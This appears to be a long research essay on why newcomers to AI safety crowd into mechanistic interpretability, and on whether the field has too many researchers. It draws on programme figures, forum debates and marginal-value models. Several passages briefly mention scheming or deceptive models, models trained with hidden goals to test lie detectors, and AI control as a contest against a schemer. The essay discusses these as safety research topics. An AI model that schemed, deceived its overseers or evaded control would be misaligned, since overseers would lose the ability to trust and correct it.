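AI Safety Camp is a three-month online programme in which teams work on projects chosen in advance. It grouped its projects for January to April 2026 by category, and they include both research and public outreach, such as a new YouTube channel. Counting the interpretability projects would allow a rough comparison with SPAR, but it wouldn't give a share of participants, because the list doesn't show how many people joined each team. A proper comparison would also need figures for the Anthropic Fellows Program and LASR Labs, where newcomers also do supervised research. Without those figures, MATS and SPAR are weak evidence about training programmes in general.

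ARENA is a course, so the closest equivalent to a share of newcomers is the share of teaching time. ARENA's course in May and June 2026 began with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. Participants then spent one week on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, one on reinforcement learning, one on evaluations, and a final week on projects. The January and February course had the same timetable.

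Interpretability gets one of the three main teaching weeks, but participants spend part of that week building a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which is useful in most technical safety work. In 2023, ARENA's listed topics included interpretability and reinforcement learning but not evaluations, so participants now see more alternatives to interpretability than those in 2023 did. The timetable doesn't show how many participants choose interpretability for their final project.

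Of the 26 participants who finished the course in June 2026, nine liked the interpretability week best, eight chose reinforcement learning and only one chose evaluations. One participant asked whether ARENA should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because priorities in industry were shifting. The interpretability week was popular even though several people found the pace too intense and some reported getting through only about half of the material. At the end of the course, participants rated their own ability at an average of 7.3 out of 10 in evaluations and 6.4 in mechanistic interpretability.

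## Why do newcomers choose interpretability?

The best-documented reasons newcomers choose interpretability are that they can start alone, get results within days and enjoy the work. They may also hope it will lead to a well-paid engineering job, but there is little evidence for that. There is even less for the theory that AI companies promote the field because it helps them build better products.

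Nobody seems to have asked a large group of newcomers why they chose interpretability. Most of the evidence comes from the people who train them, especially Nanda, and from forum arguments. Mentors mostly meet people who already want to work with them, so they know more about what attracts people to the field than about what deters others.

### A beginner can start alone

In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Nanda calls the subject "an unusually easy field to learn about on your own", because there are plenty of teaching materials, experiments need little computing power and results come quickly. He allows at most a month for the basics, followed by first projects of one to five days each. When a reader of an earlier guide asked how long the basics would take, Nanda's rough guesses added up to 35 to 100 hours.

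One of his exercises shows how small a project can be. The beginner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small model such as GPT-2 Small, and subtracts the average activations for the sad prompts from those for the happy ones. They then add the difference to the small model's activations while it writes. The exercise has worked if another model rates the resulting text as happier than text written without the change.

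To test an oversight method, a researcher needs a task that is too hard for the person checking it, and a way to know the right answer. Setting that up may well take longer than a beginner's whole interpretability project. Someone working on theory may not find out for years whether an idea was any good.

Quick feedback isn't always good, though. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a paper he had supervised on how tiny networks do a certain mathematical task. The experiments supported his hypothesis, so the team published. A second paper argued that the first had missed several important things, and a third said the same about both. He thinks he believes the third. A beginner can learn from an experiment within minutes that something in the network has changed, but the explanation for the change can stay wrong for years.

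Low cost is also only a partial explanation. A free online notebook is enough to start with, but Nanda's team made one set of sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activity into separate features, using about as much computing power as it takes to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. Low cost may explain why students prefer interpretability to training large models, but not why they prefer it to theoretical work such as philosophy, which needs no computers.

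The teaching materials are probably more important. Beginners can use ARENA's coding exercises, Nanda's reading list and his videos of himself doing research. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) is a guide for people such as new doctoral students. For those who don't know what to work on, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists many unsolved questions. It was written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere, including Nanda and Stephen Casper, one of the field's critics.

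People with little experience do get into mechanistic interpretability. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* (2025), five of Nanda's eight fellows in the summer 2025 cohort had done very little of it before. They had passed a demanding selection process, so they weren't typical beginners, but a field with a high entry barrier would be unlikely to fill most of its best-known training places with people so new to it.

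Interpretability's lead in teaching materials may not last. Nanda said that newer fields could catch up quickly, and ARENA already teaches evaluations. AI coding tools also make it easier to start in every empirical area. In his guide, Nanda credits them with much of the improvement he saw in his fellows over six months. If a beginner can build an AI control experiment in a weekend with an AI agent, interpretability's better tutorials matter less.

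### People enjoy it

Nanda, who studied mathematics, likes elegant ideas and says many of his colleagues do too. Before he joined the field, he had heard that nobody could understand neural networks, which he found extremely depressing. Then he came across work by Chris Olah, who largely founded mechanistic interpretability. It showed that single neurons in image models respond to recognisable things such as curves. Nanda later took apart a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and found that it used trigonometry, the kind of discovery that few other areas of AI safety offer.

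One reader of his guide wrote that they probably wouldn't apply to his programme because they were busy with their children, but would keep learning because it was "super fun and interesting". This is only one person's comment, but it is useful evidence because someone who isn't applying has no career reason to say this.

The attraction isn't new either. In a comment on an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, the organiser of an AI safety programme recalled a surge of mechanistic interpretability teams at AI Safety Camp in 2021. The organiser had supported them because the research seemed cool, and wrote that it "nerdsniped many". This account comes from a critic, who now accuses Anthropic's founders of having made their safety work look more tractable than it was. The surge came before ChatGPT, so the recent boom in AI jobs is unlikely to explain it.

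Wiblin wondered why control or oversight wouldn't be just as absorbing. Nanda's answer was that most safety researchers are bad at marketing. They could present control as a contest of wits against a possibly superhuman schemer, he said, but they rarely do. He described working out how to market research as one of his hobbies. Interpretability also produces good demonstrations. Anthropic once turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Nanda said that very few of the people who were excited about this asked whether a simple written instruction would have done the same. (He thinks it probably wouldn't have, quite.)

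Some people may also join because others have. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that "mechanistic interpretability" names a cultural movement as well as having technical meanings. A movement gives newcomers people to talk to, and AI control was much less of a movement when many of today's researchers were choosing a field. But this is a guess about motives, and it is hard to check because people rarely admit to following a crowd.

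The best-known public invitation came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI models. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced systems within 5 to 10 years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He urged researchers to join the field at what seemed an ideal time. He said it needed many more academics and independent researchers, who could do much of the work without huge computing resources, and suggested that neuroscientists in particular consider switching. He also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and mentioned Anthropic's own vacancies.

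This appeal from the head of a leading AI company must have reached people who had never heard of interpretability. But it can't have caused the field's peak at MATS, which came more than a year earlier, and interpretability's share of the programme was about a quarter both before and after the essay. The essay also doesn't contradict the complaint that interpretability draws too much safety talent. Amodei argued that interpretability deserved more attention compared with the constant stream of new models, but he didn't ask whether the next safety researcher would do more good working on interpretability or on control.

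### Outsiders recognise the results

A newcomer without a reputation needs something to show a future employer. In his guide, Nanda describes hiring as an uncertain bet by a manager who has little information and whose applicants all want to look good. He argues that published research is the best credential because it's hard to fake. Publishing is relatively easy in interpretability. A project can take weeks instead of years, and a beginner can start with a blog post and move on to a workshop paper, which has to meet a much lower standard than a main conference paper. Nanda says that fellows new to the field often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months.

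Other areas differ in how easily they produce such papers. Another commenter on the Transformer article wrote that most MATS fellows publish at a major conference, and that those who don't are doing research that academics don't find interesting. The commenter's example was Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A fellow there might influence a politician without producing anything a hiring committee would count as a publication.

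Outsiders' respect for interpretability is far from universal. An older forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, described mechanistic interpretability as "probably the most broadly respected direction in the field" of alignment. But Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wrote that everyone in interpretability is used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Amodei complained about cultural resistance in academia and about reports that ICML had rejected a popular workshop on what looked like a pretext. These accounts are compatible, because an engineer may well respect interpretability less than a new training method but more than a philosophical argument about superintelligence. A newcomer to AI safety is mostly choosing among the less respected options.

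Interpretability also attracts newcomers because they don't need unusual beliefs to find it worthwhile. What happens inside a language model is a good scientific question even if AI never threatens anyone. Many academics would find the premise of control research much stranger. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the rocket analogy had talked to a fair number of people entering interpretability, and thought this was one of the main attractions. The commenter said the projects were cleaner than elsewhere in alignment, and the subject was less weird to academics and to people who hadn't thought much about alignment. This account is second-hand, but it's about as close as anyone has come to a survey of entrants. It is also consistent with the large number of academics who publish on interpretability without any link to a safety organisation.

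### The rocket analogy

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, the LessWrong post from October 2024, offered a less flattering explanation. The author was surprised that the space race took up 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a particular part of the moon takes very similar technology to landing one on a Soviet city. The author was also surprised that interpretability increasingly dominated alignment, and a friend similarly explained that a company that can see inside its models can find and fix their inefficiencies. If that is the reason, many researchers think they are helping to save the world while they build tools that will bring dangerous systems closer. The author advised people to work out for themselves how their research would reduce the risk, and to ask who would cite it.

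The first objection came from a commenter who didn't think anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to AI capabilities that wouldn't have come about anyway. The author brought up Hyena, a network design meant to handle long texts more efficiently, and Anthropic's work on steering models through their features. The commenter doubted that either was much better than the alternatives, and thought the field was popular for a simpler reason, which was that people can make progress on well-defined projects and soon find out whether they have. The commenter said that most research that might help to align a superintelligent system offers neither, and called it "utterly soul grinding".

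The commenter also noted that the heads of AI companies find interpretability far more appealing than "weird philosophy", but far less appealing than reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for making chatbots helpful. This is a serious problem for the post's argument, because if commercial usefulness decided which safety work grew, training methods should have attracted the enthusiasm that went to interpretability.

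Someone else thought the benefits were real but hard to trace. They said Olah's work had changed the way many engineers think about neural networks, much as a good textbook might, and had probably led to better models as a result. Someone replied that organisations usually underfund such diffuse benefits because they can't easily connect them to particular results. Another commenter disputed the history, saying that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles and a similar amount went on spacecraft, which are not much use for delivering nuclear weapons.

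The post's author later stood by the claim that interpretability could speed up AI development, but agreed that its accessibility explained much of its popularity and was the more visible reason to newcomers. A company's reasons for paying an interpretability team can be completely different from a student's reasons for wanting to join it, and the post gives no evidence for either.

### Training for another job

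Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggested a different commercial link. Habryka argued that interpretability is the kind of alignment research that best trains people to become ordinary machine learning engineers, and that young researchers choose it partly to gain skills and credentials that will help them in later jobs. In Habryka's account, Anthropic and Google DeepMind like to sponsor interpretability internships and mentoring because they already know how to judge such work and think these recruits are more likely to move on to building more capable models.

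A sceptical commenter thought it likely that some people enter interpretability to build skills for a better-paid job, but much less likely that companies fund it to recruit for capabilities work. The commenter doubted that anyone hiring for interpretability at Google DeepMind had this motive, or that the company supported Nanda's mentoring for such a reason, but found it plausible as a motive for junior hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team. Habryka then made the weaker claim that Google DeepMind would be less happy for employees to spend time mentoring if machine learning researchers didn't respect the results. That is easier to believe, but it would also apply to most empirical safety research.

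The evidence on careers is mixed. Wiblin wrote that seven of the 50 junior researchers Nanda had mentored were working at major AI companies. That makes such a job a realistic hope, though the figure may include jobs outside safety. Nanda recommends that people who are struggling to get into any field learn some interpretability, because they will pick up technical skills.

But interpretability isn't an obvious choice for newcomers who want an engineering job. Nanda warns in his guide that his curriculum is often good enough for academic labs, but that most industry labs expect much stronger engineering. One of his readers pointed out that employers value experience of training models on many processors at once. Beginners in interpretability do well to avoid such work, so the small experiments that make the field easy to enter also make it worse preparation for industry. A would-be engineer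 might learn more from MATS's control and oversight mentors, who care more about software engineering. A recent graduate, commenting on another post that encouraged people to enter the field, worried that interpretability was too niche and academic to help with later technical jobs.

Another commenter asked Habryka whether people might choose interpretability because it uses machine learning skills they already have, rather than to learn machine learning. Nanda's belief that he would do worse in another subfield fits this explanation. Most newcomers seem less attached to interpretability, since the great majority of applicants to MATS's interpretability streams also applied to evaluations.

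Control had fewer tutorials, a smaller community and less good publicity when newcomers were choosing a field, which would explain why they chose interpretability over it. Control researchers could provide all three. A background in machine learning would explain why people avoid theory, but not why they choose interpretability, because it prepares them just as well for evaluations, control or robustness. The same is true of publishable results and of companies that know how to assess the work, since those other fields have them too.

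### Looking under the streetlight

The commenter who thought interpretability was popular because people make progress in it often accuses the field of the streetlight effect, which means searching where it is easiest to look. On this view, researchers gather around problems where an experiment can succeed this month, while the problems that will decide whether very powerful AI is safe may be somewhere else.

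Some evidence for this comes from inside the field. Nanda warns newcomers about fads, and counts small improvements to sparse autoencoders among the recent ones. He often sees beginners working on topics he thinks are no longer productive, and says he co-wrote some of the papers in the latest fad. He thinks researchers in a young field systematically favour projects where they expect to make progress, because most projects fail and any success is exciting. If people can choose the wrong topic within interpretability because it is easier, they can probably choose the wrong field for the same reason.

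Still, if two problems matter equally, a researcher will usually do more good on the one where progress is possible. Ryan Kidd made a similar argument when a reader complained that MATS's summer 2023 cohort had too many projects with clear feedback. Kidd replied that research that frequently "touches reality" often has the highest expected value, and that MATS also supported more speculative work in case it led somewhere new.

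So the critic also has to show that advanced AI would be little safer even if interpretability researchers solved the problems they find tractable. The critic must then show that researchers would have a reasonable chance of making progress on problems nobody yet knows how to approach. Otherwise, moving a good researcher from interpretability to one of those problems would only waste their time.

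An advocate of theory defended both points in another LessWrong thread. The advocate argued that interpretability researchers mostly look for concepts they already understand, and that this will fail once an AI system thinks in ways that are new to people. The advocate therefore thought it better to pay talented newcomers to work on the core problems independently, even with money taken from existing research. The advocate also saw no guarantee that there is an easy route to the important problems, and few signs of one.

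The first point is too strong. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about researchers who extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to grandmasters. He knows of no other case in which anyone has extracted superhuman knowledge from a model, and he thinks chess is easier than most subjects, so the example shows little more than that it's possible. The second point is largely a bet. An opponent in the thread expected the most useful research to come from people who try something simple, get a strange result and follow it up. Nobody has solved the kind of problem they had in mind, so neither could point to a record of theorists or experimenters doing so.

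The streetlight argument applies much better to theory than to control. Control researchers can run experiments on today's models and publish the results, so progress in control is fairly easy to make and show. The field had fewer people teaching newcomers how to start, and a good tutorial could help bring in more researchers.

The opponent also remarked that no topic is easy to study until someone makes it so. Nanda's guide gives the example of lie detectors for language models, which used to be very hard to develop because nobody could be sure when a model was lying, and so could not test a detector. Researchers have since learned to train models with false beliefs or hidden goals that the researchers choose, which gives them models to test a detector on. Nanda now suggests experimenting with such models as a beginner's project.

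## When does a research area have too many people?

A research area has too many people when the next person to join it would do more good somewhere else. This can happen even in an area with an excellent record, as childhood vaccination shows. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, expanding vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Vaccines work as well now as they did then, but organisations such as Gavi have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest programmes a donor can support today cost around $3,000 per life saved.

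Interpretability could be in the same position. A newcomer needs to know what the 123rd researcher would add to the 122 in McAleese's count.

### Neglectedness

Marginal value is hard to observe, so people often judge it by neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives relative to its importance. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* separates the parts of this idea. Scale is the good done by solving a given percentage of the problem. Solvability is the percentage of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness, in this narrower sense, is the percentage by which one more person increases the resources. Multiplying the three makes the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. (Many writers call the first two importance and tractability.)

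By McAleese's figures, one more person would increase the control workforce by 9% and the interpretability workforce by 0.8%. A newcomer would therefore do 11 times as much good in control if scale and solvability were the same for both areas, but nobody has shown that they are. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that researchers give neglectedness too much weight because it is often the easiest of the three factors to estimate.

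It is also hard to infer anything from the size of a field. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a case where everyone has the same values, is well informed and works wherever they can add the most. People would keep moving into the better areas until one more person would add the same amount in any of them. Large areas would be large because they were valuable, and a newcomer would add no more by picking a small one. Even when these conditions only partly hold, the people who chose a large area may know something about its value that a newcomer doesn't.

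Neglectedness is most useful when people have stayed away from an area for reasons unrelated to its value, so it matters why newcomers chose interpretability. Its size would be a reason to trust it if they chose it by comparing areas carefully. But if many of them chose it because it has good tutorials and is fun, its size is little evidence of its value, and an area with worse tutorials could easily be a better choice.

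### Why each researcher adds less than the last

People usually assume that the value of a field grows with the logarithm of the effort put into it, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Owen Cotton-Barratt explained why in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. His argument assumes that a field has many separate problems, that about equal numbers of them take ten, a hundred and a thousand days, and that the hard problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest will finish the ten-day problems with a tenth of the effort that the hundred-day problems need, and get the same benefit from each group. Every tenfold increase in total effort therefore completes one more group of the same value.

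Researchers don't usually know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also considered what would happen if they worked on everything at once. In one example there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When total effort rises from 200 units to 1,000, the value of an extra unit falls to about a quarter of what it was, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. He was sceptical even of this small difference, because it arises from the imaginary field running out of problems, while real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

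Returns on medical research have fallen sharply. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per dollar of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, after adjusting for inflation. But whether returns seem to be falling can depend on what one counts. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which suggests falling returns. Yet each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year, as the neglectedness post's author pointed out in a comment. AI safety has no agreed unit of progress, so nobody can plot interpretability's returns to see whether they are falling.

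The logarithm is therefore a default for people who know little about a problem's structure. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* called it "essentially an ignorance prior".

### A worked example

Suppose that each area of safety research has n people and a weight w, which combines its scale and its solvability. The total value of the field is then

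V = w₁ ln(n₁) + w₂ ln(n₂) + w₃ ln(n₃) + …

An area's weight measures how much the field would gain from doubling that area's staff. If interpretability has 20% of the total weight, doubling its staff would be worth a quarter as much as doubling the staff of all the other areas combined.

One more person in an area with weight w and n people adds about w/n to the total, since w/n is the derivative of w ln(n). If w/n is higher in control than in interpretability, moving somebody from interpretability to control raises the total. The total is highest when w/n is the same in every area, which happens when each area's share of the people equals its share of the weight.

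McAleese counted 122 staff at organisations working on interpretability and 482 working on the rest of technical safety. If interpretability has 10% of the weight, one more person there adds 0.10/122, which is 0.44 times the 0.90/482 added by one more person elsewhere in technical safety. The table shows the same calculation for two other weights.

| Interpretability's share of the weight | Best number of people, out of 604 | Value of one more person, compared with other safety work |
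|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 121 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 181 | 1.7 |

These weights are invented to show how the answer depends on a number that nobody has measured. At a weight of 20%, the field would be almost exactly the right size. A critic who thinks it is much too big has to assume a weight well below that, and a defender who wants it to grow has to assume a higher one.

One way to get closer to real weights would be to ask experts. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, ranks areas by importance multiplied by tractability, which is close to what w means here. It defined a tractable area as one where about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. That puts slow research at a disadvantage, as the survey acknowledges, and a ranking doesn't show how far apart two areas are. (The evidence on what interpretability's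 weight should be comes in the next section.)

The example also shows that an area can be twice the right size without wasting much effort. At a weight of 10%, interpretability has about 62 people too many, but a perfectly divided field of about 580 people would do as well as the actual 604, so the misallocation wastes about 4% of the field's effort. Most of the surplus researchers would still be doing something useful. But the choice matters a lot for an individual who could work equally well in either place, because the better option is worth 2.3 times the worse one.

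A newcomer can have a good reason to avoid interpretability even if it isn't too big, because another area may be much too small. Treating "the rest of technical safety" as one area hides this. Suppose interpretability deserves exactly the 20% it has, but control deserves 5%, or about 30 people instead of 11. The next person would then add 2.8 times as much in control as in interpretability. Control would be the better choice as long as it deserved more than 1.8% of the weight.

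### Personal fit and comparative advantage

The calculations so far are for people who are equally productive in every area. For anyone else, the value of a place in each area has to be multiplied by their productivity there. At a weight of 10%, a person should choose interpretability only if they would be at least about 2.3 times as productive there as in other safety work. At 30%, they should choose it even if they would be only 60% as productive there.

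80,000 Hours writes that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. *Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the 80,000 Hours framework, argues that such differences can dwarf the effect of crowding. But that figure compares different people in the same field, and the relevant comparison is between the same person's prospects in two fields. A brilliant interpretability researcher might be just as brilliant at control. Someone like Nanda, who says he would be much less effective elsewhere, may well be more than twice as good at interpretability as at other safety research. A recent graduate with no particular preference probably isn't, and 80,000 Hours warns that people underestimate how knowledgeable and enthusiastic they could become about a new problem.

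A group that coordinates also has to consider comparative advantage, which means being better suited to one kind of work than to others, relative to other people. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example in which Carlie would produce 2 units of value in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 and 4. If each job needs only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave should do research, for a total of 8 units, compared with 6 if they swapped. Dave does research even though Carlie is better at it and he is better at outreach.

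By the same reasoning, if interpretability has too many people, the ones who should leave aren't necessarily its weakest researchers. One researcher might produce 10 units of work in interpretability or 8 in control, while a second might produce 3 or 1. At a weight of 10%, each unit of interpretability is worth 0.44 units of other work. The first researcher's 10 units are then worth 4.4, less than the 8 they could produce in control, so they should move. The second researcher's 3 units are worth 1.3, more than the 1 they could produce in control, so they should stay.

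Coordination only works if people respond to one another's choices. For example, if Dave will do outreach regardless, and a second person in outreach would add nothing, Carlie should do research. In practice, someone choosing between interpretability and control can rarely know who else is choosing or what those people are good at. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends starting with the job in which one would have the most impact without coordination, then adjusting for what one learns about others. Hiring managers are a good source of this information because they have seen the other applicants.

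### Recruits who would otherwise have done something else

The displacement rate is the share of people entering interpretability who would otherwise have done other safety work. At a weight of 10% and with equal productivity, each recruit to interpretability adds 44% as much as an average recruit adds elsewhere, and other safety work loses one average recruit's contribution for each person displaced. Recruitment therefore does net harm only if the displacement rate is above 44%. At a weight of 20% the threshold is 99%, and at 30% recruitment helps even if every recruit would otherwise have done other safety work.

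Suppose a course brings 100 people into interpretability, 30 of whom would otherwise have worked on something like control. At a weight of 10%, the course adds 44 units and takes away 30, so safety research gains 14. It would gain 70 from a course that brought the same 100 people into other safety work. The interpretability course is better than no course, but much worse than the alternative unless most of those people would only have come for interpretability.

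Displacement can also work in the opposite direction. Most jobs have several good applicants, and 80,000 Hours suggests asking what the others would do if they didn't get the job. If someone joins an interpretability team and the runner-up goes into AI control instead, control gains a researcher and interpretability gains only the difference in ability between the two. A later section covers what is known about the real displacement rate.

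### When the curve has a different shape

The value of each additional researcher might fall more slowly than the logarithm implies. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) assumed in 2021 that doubling donations through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, reduces the value of the next dollar by 23%, compared with 50% on a logarithmic curve. If the right share for interpretability is 10% and its returns follow this gentler curve, the next recruit there adds 0.73 times as much as elsewhere instead of 0.44. They would need to be only 1.4 times as productive in interpretability to justify joining. Crowding would still matter, but personal fit would decide many more cases. The gentler curve would weaken the case against joining interpretability if the field is too big, and the case for joining if it is too small.

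In very young fields, each new person may add more value than the last. 80,000 Hours thinks this can happen when fewer than about 100 people work on a problem. Interpretability is probably past that point, but control, with 11 people in McAleese's table, is not. *A cause can be too neglected* explains that an investment may achieve little if it is too small to cover the set-up costs. This gives a lone newcomer a reason to prefer interpretability, where the tools and colleagues already exist, but it also gives a funder or fellowship that could send 30 people into control at once a reason to do so.

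A different exception applies when work has value only once the job is finished. *Against neglectedness* gives examples such as eliminating a disease or developing a vaccine. If a job takes 10,000 years of work and half of it is useless without the other half, the last year's work is worth no more than the first. The fact that many people already work on it is then no reason to stay away, and may be a good sign, because the job is more likely to get finished.

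Whether interpretability is like this depends on its aim. Fully reverse-engineering a powerful model might be worth little until it is nearly complete, so researchers with that aim could argue for many more people if they expect that the larger group could finish in time. Pragmatic interpretability consists of separate tasks, which makes it closer to Cotton-Barratt's field of separate problems, so the usual diminishing returns should apply as more people join.

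Cotton-Barratt also excluded fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next biggest. Such a discovery makes progress jump, so actual progress doesn't follow a smooth curve. Expected progress still can, because someone who has no idea how hard a problem is should roughly expect each doubling of effort to bring the same chance of success. Unforeseeable breakthroughs are therefore no reason to prefer interpretability to, for example, theory, unless there is reason to think interpretability is more likely to produce one.

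*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that even if progress depends on the best researchers instead of their number, a larger pool helps because its best member will tend to be better. But the chance that a new recruit is the best so far falls as a field grows. If recruits are drawn at random, that chance is 1 in 123 for the 123rd person in interpretability and 1 in 12 for the 12th person in AI control, which is the same 1/n decline as in the model.

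### Help from other fields

Areas of safety research help each other. A better probe, for example, might let a control team notice when a model is misbehaving. Interpretability's weight should include any benefit it brings to other areas, and people who leave that benefit out will underestimate how large the field should be. Likewise, the weights of control and evaluations should include the benefits they bring to interpretability.

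The areas might depend on each other so much that none is worth anything alone. One could then multiply them instead of adding them, which gives

V = n₁^w₁ × n₂^w₂ × n₃^w₃ × …

Economists often use this kind of formula, and 80,000 Hours applies a version with equal weights to Carlie and Dave. It changes none of the comparisons above, because the logarithm of this product is the sum in the worked example. The best shares are therefore the same, and if interpretability has a weight of 10%, the next person there still adds 0.44 times as much as the next person elsewhere. Needing all of these areas is a good reason to keep some people in interpretability, but it doesn't show that the field's share of people should be larger than its weight.

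Including the academics McAleese's count leaves out would probably lower the relative value of adding an interpretability researcher. Suppose they contribute as much useful interpretability work as 60 extra safety researchers, and nothing comparable in the other areas. At a weight of 20%, the value of one more interpretability researcher would fall from 0.99 to about two thirds of what the same person would add elsewhere. But academics also publish a great deal on subjects such as adversarial robustness, so only the difference between their contributions to interpretability and to the other areas counts.

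Past work should count as well. 80,000 Hours argues that for a problem that needs solving only once, the relevant figure is all the effort ever spent on it, not this year's. By that measure, interpretability looks more crowded compared with control, which is newer. But much of the older interpretability work studied small or outdated models. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that alignment research becomes more relevant as the first superintelligent system gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that it will use the techniques they are studying. The early work may therefore have left more useful research to do than you would expect from its volume.

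### Places to work

A newcomer adds w/n only if they can find a place to do the research. A commenter on the tractability post once assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and couldn't find any organisation to fund. Control does have organisations, but a newcomer may still fail to find a mentor there, and someone who spends a year applying adds nothing in that time. This favours interpretability for now because it has more jobs. It is also a reason to create more places in control, which would remove that advantage.

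A limited number of jobs can also be a reason not to go into interpretability. If 50 people apply for one job on an interpretability team and the best two are nearly equal, hiring one instead of the other makes almost no difference to the field. The number of researchers then depends on the number of jobs, and training another applicant mostly adds another competitor for the same jobs.

### Spreading people across areas

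Advice that is right for one person can be wrong for a whole community. If interpretability has 10% of the weight, the first person to leave for other work more than doubles their contribution. After about 62 people have moved, the next person wouldn't increase their contribution by moving, and if everybody followed the advice, interpretability would soon be the neglected area. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* raises this objection to using the three-factor framework to guide entire research communities or grantmakers. Communities and grantmakers need to ask how many people each area should have, which 80,000 Hours calls the portfolio approach.

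The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, made the classic case for such a portfolio in science. *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* describes one of his scenarios, in which the evidence in chemistry slightly favors Lavoisier's theory over the older phlogiston theory, and every rational chemist switches to it at about the same time. Each chemist would be right to believe the better-supported theory, but the community would do better if some kept working on the other one, in case it turned out to be true.

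The logarithmic model has this caution built in, perhaps too strongly. It makes the first person in an empty area infinitely valuable, so every area with any weight gets somebody. Because expected value in the model depends only on the average weight, someone who thinks interpretability's weight is equally likely to be 10% or 30% should act as if it were 20%. A critic and a defender who took each other's views as seriously as their own could therefore agree that the field is about the right size.

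Other models of variety in science are more contested. Weisberg and Muldoon, in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists using different search strategies to explore an unknown landscape of research approaches. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, replied that deliberately seeking new approaches needn't be the best strategy, and that the simulation hadn't shown a benefit from dividing the work. So we can't assume that a more varied set of safety projects is better. Moving people from a large area to a tiny one makes sense only if there is a plausible case that the tiny area matters.

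Even if everyone agreed on the right shares, it would take time to reach them. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* discusses the difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another and concludes that training and recruitment need careful planning. Suppose interpretability should have 10% of technical safety researchers and nobody will switch areas. If the field grew by 21% a year, as McAleese estimated, and every newcomer joined another area, interpretability's share would take nearly four years to fall from 20% to 10%.

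## Does interpretability earn its share of researchers?

Interpretability has earned a place in AI safety, but its record is a weak argument for expanding the field. Its clearest successes, such as low-compute detectors for harmful requests and a fix for a safety test that had stopped working, came from simple tools. Researchers put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, which have mostly performed worse than simple tools in fair comparisons. The field's most ambitious aim, a near-complete account of how a large model works, still looks far away.

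How many researchers should work on mechanistic interpretability depends on how much AI safety would gain from doubling their number. Evidence about the field's results can raise or lower a guess at that gain.

### The 2023 critique

Nanda listed 20 ways in which interpretability might reduce the risk from AI. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, disagreed with most of them. His main complaint was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He expected that if Google DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would have done so mainly through ordinary prompting.

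He cared most about deception, because catching it was the usual reason for doing the research. He cited alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's ladder of eight levels of transparency. Only the top two levels offered any means of fighting deception, and the field had reached level two. There might also be no deceptive plan to find, because a model that would seize power if it could needn't be planning to while it can't, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't plan for what it would do in a jungle.

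Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. Charbel-Raphaël thought this was the wrong test, because a feature that responds to guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun. Likewise, a model can represent the concept of lying, and even be able to lie, without lying.

He also thought too many junior researchers were doing this work. At ARENA in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research drew about three times as many people as its other technical hackathons. Applicants to the popular MATS streams tried hard, got rejected and lost motivation.

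The person who ran that ARENA course objected that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and group work, and that many participants chose interpretability because they had spent weeks around people who worked on it. The 14 projects are therefore weak evidence about what participants went on to do.

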